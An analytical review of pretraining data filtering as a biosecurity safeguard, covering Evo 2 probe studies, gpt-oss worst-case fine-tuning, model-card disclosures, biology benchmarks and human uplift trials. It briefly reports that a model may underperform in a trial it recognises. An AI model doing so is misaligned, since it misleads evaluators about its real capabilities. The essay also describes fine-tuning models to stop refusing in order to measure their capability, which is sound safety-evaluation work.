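Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read the activations of an older language model to say whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random type and kept it the same throughout. The activations can't encode these invented types, so a probe can only memorise which word has which. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

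$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammar task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, though it would have looked slightly better than the linear probe on the real task alone.

Control tasks are also flawed, because the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels was lower with an untrained model than with the trained one.

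An untrained copy of the model is a useful control. It has the same structure but random parameters, so anything a probe reads from it must come from the input and the labels, not from training. *Genomic Foundationless Models* compared seven genomic models with untrained copies on 52 tasks and found that the copies performed surprisingly well. Pretraining seemed to help models that read DNA in chunks of several letters, whereas Evo 2 reads it one letter at a time. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar result when it probed models of brain signals: untrained copies equalled or beat three of six trained models at identifying stages of sleep. Scores also varied between untrained copies, by 0.03 on average and once by more than 0.11, so a single copy gives only a rough baseline.

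Researchers can also skip the model and fit a predictor directly to the sequence, with each letter converted to numbers. *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* (Tang, Somia and colleagues, 2025) compares DNA language models with such a baseline. The table lists the controls that would help interpret Evo 2's results and whether Wei and colleagues report them.

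| Control | Explanation it tests | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| New examples for testing | The probe memorised its labels | Yes |
| A general language model's activations | Any large set of activations would do | Yes |
| Random labels | The probe can learn almost anything | No |
| An untrained copy of Evo 2 | The model's structure is enough | No |
| The sequence alone | The input is enough | No |
| Close relatives kept on one side of the split | The probe only recognises relatives | No |

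### How far the language-model comparison goes

Llama is a sensible comparison because it has the same number of layers as Evo 2 and the same number of activations in each layer. A probe therefore has the same number of weights to fit in either model. On the second task, the best correlation from Evo 2 was 77% higher than the best from Llama, so the number of activations can't explain Evo 2's result.

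But Llama was not trained on DNA sequences, so Evo 2's advantage could come from general familiarity with DNA, which nobody tried to remove, rather than from anything specific to the excluded viruses. Llama still reached a correlation of 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's, which suggests that a fair amount of the signal lies in the sequences and labels themselves.

With 332 test examples, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are roughly 0.37 to 0.54 for Evo 2 and 0.16 to 0.36 for Llama (own calculations). If the examples are independent, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. They probably aren't, since they all come from one type of virus and many are likely to be close relatives with similar measurements. If they were equivalent to fewer than about 150 independent examples, the gap would no longer be statistically significant (own calculation, treating the two correlations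 as unrelated).

Another problem is that if a test example has a close relative among the 37 labelled ones, a probe can do well by recognising the family and repeating its value. Wei and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that differences between groups of genes had inflated scores in another study. They reply that it doesn't directly apply to their work because they predict a continuous quantity over whole genomes. This is unconvincing because relatives can share a continuous value as easily as a yes-or-no label.

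The 0.46 is also the best result from any layer, and the researchers appear to have picked that layer by its test score. This matters less, because if all 32 layers were pure noise, the best would reach only about 0.11 (own calculation), and they chose Llama's layer the same way. On the first task, they chose the layer without using the test examples.

The probe results after further training are harder to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' interpretation. Evo 2's predictions of the excluded sequences improved a lot, and its outputs on the first task also improved, but the probe's score on that task hardly changed. On the second task, the best correlation rose by only 5%. Wei and colleagues take the flat result on the first task as a sign that the knowledge was already in the activations. It could equally mean that the probes measured something other than knowledge of these viruses, since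 a measure of that knowledge should rise when training supplies more of it.

### Absent from the data, present in the model

Even so, it would be surprising if Evo 2 had learned nothing relevant to the excluded viruses. A standard result in information theory limits what a filtered model can know. If θ stands for the model's parameters, *D* for the data left after filtering and *Y* for some fact, then

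$$I(\theta;\,Y) \le I(D;\,Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the quantity that Deeb and Roger used to define removal. The model can't contain more information about the fact than its training data did. But the right-hand side is zero only if nothing left in the data offers a clue, and no filter can promise that.

All living things build proteins in much the same way, so the DNA of some organisms contains clues about the DNA of others. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 had learned where genes start and stop without being given this information, and even that some groups of organisms use different stop signals. Many of the same rules apply to viruses, because they rely on their hosts' machinery to make proteins. A model could therefore learn something about viruses from the DNA of other organisms, much as someone who has read only Spanish and French can make some sense of an Italian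 newspaper.

This would also explain how the output test could fail while a probe succeeded. The output test measures only how familiar a sequence is to Evo 2, and all the excluded viruses score as unfamiliar. A probe can ignore familiarity and weight the features that matter for the task.

Wei and colleagues argue that such generalisation is what makes filtering risky. For misuse, it may not matter whether the model contained the knowledge or only made it easy to work out. If so, the risk depends on how much better somebody could predict with the model than without it. Comparing the model with a control predictor fitted to the sequence alone would have measured this.

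### What the developers have said since

Evo 2's developers do not appear to have answered the probe results. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), a statement marking the paper's publication in *Nature* that March, doesn't mention the probes. It repeats that the exclusions weakened predictions about human viruses, and adds that attempts to generate these viruses' proteins gave "effectively random" sequences.

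In August, The New York Times (2026) reported that the developers had withheld these viruses and that "as a result" the model can't generate genomes of viruses that could threaten people. The developers' tests support only the weaker claim that the released model did badly when they tried this. The probe study doesn't refute the report, because it tested prediction and left generation for later work. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, a separate study of the same exclusion, starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how well such filtering withstands further training.

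### Whether the lesson carries over to language models

Language models can also infer facts that their training data leaves out. Besides the experiment with the unnamed city, *Connecting the Dots* trained some models only on the results of individual coin flips, and they could then identify whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs, could describe the rule connecting them. A filtered language model could likewise infer some hazardous biology from the ordinary biology left in its data, as the Deep Ignorance models may have done.

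But much of what a weapons filter targets is less predictable than the rules for building proteins. It includes specific names, quantities and experimental results that someone who had read everything else on the subject would still have to look up. The Deep Ignorance models also showed no sign of hidden biology knowledge after training on unrelated articles.

Outputs may be a worse guide to what a genomic model has learned than they are for a language model. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that the next piece of DNA is so hard to predict from its surroundings that models' predictions stay uncertain and differ from one model to another. If so, a gap between outputs and activations could appear even in unfiltered genomic models. But Evo 2 scores well on bacterial and human proteins, which suggests this is not the full explanation.

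Probes could give stronger evidence in a language model than in Evo 2. The sequence that Evo 2 reads partly determines the measurement, whereas the question "In what year was this tournament held?" doesn't contain the year. If a probe identified the right years for tournaments that none of its labelled examples mentioned, and did no better than chance on an untrained copy of the model, the dates would almost certainly have come from the model's parameters.

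## Released open-weight models: what developers claim and what their tests show

Evo 2's developers named the viruses they left out of the training data and published a test of the effect. Developers of large open-weight language models, which anyone can download and modify, have mostly disclosed less. They publish many tests of how capable or dangerous a finished model is, but hardly any that compare a filtered model with an unfiltered baseline. Tests of the finished model help a developer decide whether to release it, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a filter removed any knowledge.

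### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with 117 billion parameters, along with a smaller version. The pretraining section of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has one sentence about filtering. OpenAI writes that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The sentence leaves out how the filters work, how much text they removed and how the filtering affected the model.

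OpenAI was not unusual in this. O'Brien and colleagues cite several developers who had mentioned filtering harmful text, and note that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was or how they judged the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often omit the amount of data removed and the computing power used to remove it, which makes filters hard to compare. Stella Biderman, a co-author of Deep Ignorance, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright concerns. A company could still publish one score with the filter and one without it despite these concerns.

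### How dangerous somebody could make the model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss much more thoroughly on a different question. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to find out how capable a determined attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They judged the result against OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

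The strengthened model beat OpenAI's o3, which is below the threshold, by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues added that releasing it might slightly raise the biological capabilities available in open-weight models. They did not give rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

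This result is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't show whether the filter worked. A model that still has all its hazardous knowledge can stay below the threshold because it is bad at planning or at finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure. A model without that knowledge could cross the threshold if further training or a search tool supplied what the filter had removed.

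In one of the four tests, a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score was not evidence that it lacked the knowledge. The strengthened version scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in their study partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to new ability, so the rise does not measure the knowledge the model already had.

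### The nearest thing to a baseline

The same study also tested, on a small scale, the effect of reducing biology data in training. Besides applying the CBRN filters, OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss. It had not done this for o4-mini, another of its models, which scored about the same as gpt-oss on general tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two models scored about the same there after the researchers trained both not to refuse. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", though they also took the result as a hint that attackers could not gain much by putting the missing text back.

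O'Brien has called OpenAI's results negative and hard to reconcile with the positive ones from Deep Ignorance and Anthropic. The results may not conflict, because the experiments were different. Deep Ignorance removed every document that its filter flagged, while the o4-mini comparison tested a reduction by half. If a model's loss on medical text falls from 3.9 to 3.0 as its training grows 50-fold, then halving the training raises the loss by only about 5% (own calculation), a difference that few exams would detect.

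The two models may also differ in size, design and later training, and equal scores on general tests don't rule out differences that favour gpt-oss in biology. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's training data went through the CBRN filters. If it did, the comparison provides no information about those filters.

Other developers' tests give a better idea of what gpt-oss knows. It scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, compared with about 40% for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, tested gpt-oss and 12 other models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of concern to biosecurity experts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts.

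A filter for hazardous biosecurity knowledge should have had the most effect on questions like these. It may have lowered gpt-oss's score, and the model may also have worked out some answers by reasoning from ordinary biology. Either way, gpt-oss can supply much of the knowledge that these tests cover, so the sentence in its model card is not good evidence that it can't.

### Filtering in the reports of 2026

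Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam describes the company's safety work as a combination of later training and "pretraining data filtering for harmful content". The detailed description lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. It does not mention text about weapons, and removing the listed material would not be expected to lower a model's score on a biology test. The report says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

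In its report on CWM, a coding model, Meta recommends release because the model did no better than comparable open models on tests of dangerous capability. That argument would be reasonable even if CWM's training data had not been filtered. The tests fall into three groups: public tests, including WMDP, many of which cover basic knowledge; private tests of skills with both peaceful and harmful uses; and private tests closer to actual harmful agents. Meta did not fine-tune CWM to bring out hidden capabilities, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

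AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot appears to be the only developer of a large open-weight language model to have published such a comparison.

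The filtered model failed 19.0% of tasks, double the other version's 9.5%, but kept about nine-tenths of that version's score (own calculations). It still outperformed its predecessor. If the test had more than about 100 tasks, the gap between the two versions is too large to be sampling error (own calculation, treating the two scores as independent). The cause of the gap is less clear, because Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the exercises used in later training. The model may therefore lack knowledge, practice or both. O'Brien considers the results weak and complains that the headlines did not reflect this.

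The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's parameters. The institute's own study of protein models found that filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, is more cautious than those developers. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company treats separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as something it still has to research.

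Developers already make matched versions of a model to test other safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of one model that had the same parameters and differed only in their safeguards. An early version with the external screening switched off rarely refused the requests in one biology test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. One version had no biological safeguards, so SecureBio could measure capability without refusals interfering. The equivalent for a filter is an unfiltered baseline, which costs far more because the developer has to pretrain a second model.

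### What the newer biology tests measure

Most WMDP questions test factual knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped create, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, so it is a better test of practical knowledge, some of which rarely appears in textbooks. Like WMDP, it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Many of its questions include images, so developers of text-only models use a subset.

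The table lists the four tests of biological knowledge in Reflection's report. For the first, third and fourth, the expert reference comes either from specialists who answered questions in their own fields or from a separate human evaluation, so it is only a rough guide.

| Test | Questions used | Subject | Expert reference | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% |
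| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% |

The first three tests also deal better with guessing. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model has to select every correct one and no others:

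$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here *Sᵢ* is the set of correct statements for question *i*, *Ŝᵢ* is the set the model selects, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. A model that selected statements at random would get about 7% of the four-statement questions and 0.1% of the ten-statement questions right, compared with 25% on WMDP (own calculations). A model that lacks the knowledge might still score higher by noticing which statements sound plausible.

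The strict scoring makes low scores harder to interpret. A model that judged 90% of statements correctly would get only 53% of the six-statement questions right, if its errors were independent (own calculation). A filtered model could therefore score badly and still know most of what the test covers. To measure missing knowledge, researchers would also need to publish accuracy on the individual statements.

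World-Class Biology gives the model no answer options. The model writes its own answer, and three other models grade it against an expert's explanation and marking scheme. Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Reflection reports Beam's score both with refusals included (37.9%) and with them left out (39.8%), so readers can see how much refusals affected the result.

All four tests are small. Beam's score on the virology test has a 95% interval of about 9 or 10 points either way (own calculation), so its rank of joint third among 13 models means little. The tests are also hard, which helps to separate leading models but would make them nearly useless for the small models in most filtering studies. If a small model scored close to zero without filtering, the test could not show whether filtering had removed any knowledge.

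SecureBio's BioTIER test measures refusals, so a high score doesn't show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. The test contains 398 high-risk requests that a model should decline and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam scored 64.6% on the high-risk requests and 97.2% on the harmless ones. Any real attempt to answer a high-risk request loses the point, even if the answer is completely wrong. A model that lacks the knowledge but tries to answer could therefore score lower than one that has the knowledge and declines.

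### Whether test scores predict help

Meta's cybersecurity results give reason not to treat knowledge scores as a measure of practical skill. Of the four models, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP cybersecurity score (70.5%) but solved the fewest of 40 practical hacking challenges (seven). gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score (61.4%) and solved the most challenges (11). With four models and so few challenges, this could easily be chance, but a good predictor would produce the opposite pattern.

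In biology, the more relevant comparison is between people who use a model and people who don't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such trials. In 2024 Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared plans for biological attacks written with a language model's help and plans written with the internet alone. They found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. That result applies to the models of the time, which were much weaker than those of 2026.

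Anthropic has run trials with several generations of Claude, which allow a rough comparison with test scores. Participants' scores for written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more critical errors. The three models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 35% to 38% to 42%.

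Anterola and colleagues caution that both the rise and the fall may be noise, because the trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. They add that a model may underperform in a trial it recognises. The results are therefore compatible with either a strong link between test scores and practical help or no link. They conclude that informational help is already large, but that measured help with the whole process of making a weapon remains low and uncertain.

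Reflection ran its own trial in 2026, with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, to write a plan for a hypothetical biological threat in five hours. An expert graded the plans on 14 criteria. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, although the two models had scored within two points of each other on both the virology and the pathogen tests.

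Almost all of the difference came from one Kimi user, who scored 56. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. Without the top scorer, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1 (own calculation). Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros suggest that most novices made no progress, but the trial had no group without a model, so it could not measure how much either model helped.

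### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

All of this concerns models that know a great deal, but a filtered model could be just as useful if it can read the information it never learned. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance scored close to chance on 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from biology abstracts. In an open-book version that included the abstract with each question, both they and the unfiltered baseline did well.

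Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the filtered models from using information supplied in the prompt, and they did badly even when it contained the answer. The researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking, though they found that no combination withstood both fine-tuning the model and giving it the abstract.

Claude was told to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract to hand, so a good open-book score shows only that the filtered models can still understand a text. The researchers also gave each model the right passage. In practice, somebody would have to find that passage, recognise that it was the right one and combine it with many others, and a model that knew nothing about the subject might be bad at all three.

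### Whether missing knowledge matters if a model can look things up

In a footnote to the 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues responded to the objection that an attacker could give a filtered model a search tool. They argued that the attacker could also use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. On this view, a model is dangerous mainly because it can supply information that its user could not easily find, and filtering removes that information.

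O'Brien withdrew the argument in the fall of 2026, saying it was too influenced by the chatbots of the previous summer. O'Brien can write code without help, but reports getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude models that run experiments around the clock. A model can get through searching and reading that a person could do in principle but may never finish. O'Brien now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that developers should invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt.

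The example answers the footnote well because it shows that a model can help people with things they already know how to do. It is weaker evidence about filtered models, because Claude was trained on code. A model that had never read any might be a poor programming assistant even with every manual available. How much a filtered model would help depends on how far general ability can make up for missing background. One commenter on O'Brien's posts argues that it can make up for much of it, since a model that knows enough physics and chemistry might work out dangerous knowledge from first principles. That should become easier as models improve, and a filter could prevent it only by removing much of the science that makes a model useful.

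Sceptics can also argue that filtering is redundant, because a developer whose model can look things up needs to monitor what it looks up, and good monitoring reduces the need for a filter. This argument is strong for models that stay on a company's own servers, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor after release. Filtering is therefore most needed for open-weight models, but it is also easiest to get around in them because users can add any documents they like.

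When a filtered model runs on a company's servers, its ability to use supplied text may even be an advantage. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities, which is a problem if vaccine researchers need capabilities that other users should not have. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only when a trusted user is working with it. The open-book result is some evidence that this could work, at least for simple questions.

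A trial could test the central disagreement directly by giving one group of novices a search engine, a second group the search engine and a filtered model, and a third group the search engine and the model's unfiltered baseline. If the second group did no better than the first, the 2025 footnote would be right about filtered models. If the second group did as well as the third, removing the knowledge would have made little practical difference. RAND's trial had an internet-only group and a group with an ordinary model, but none of the trials by RAND, Anthropic and Reflection compared a filtered model with its unfiltered baseline.
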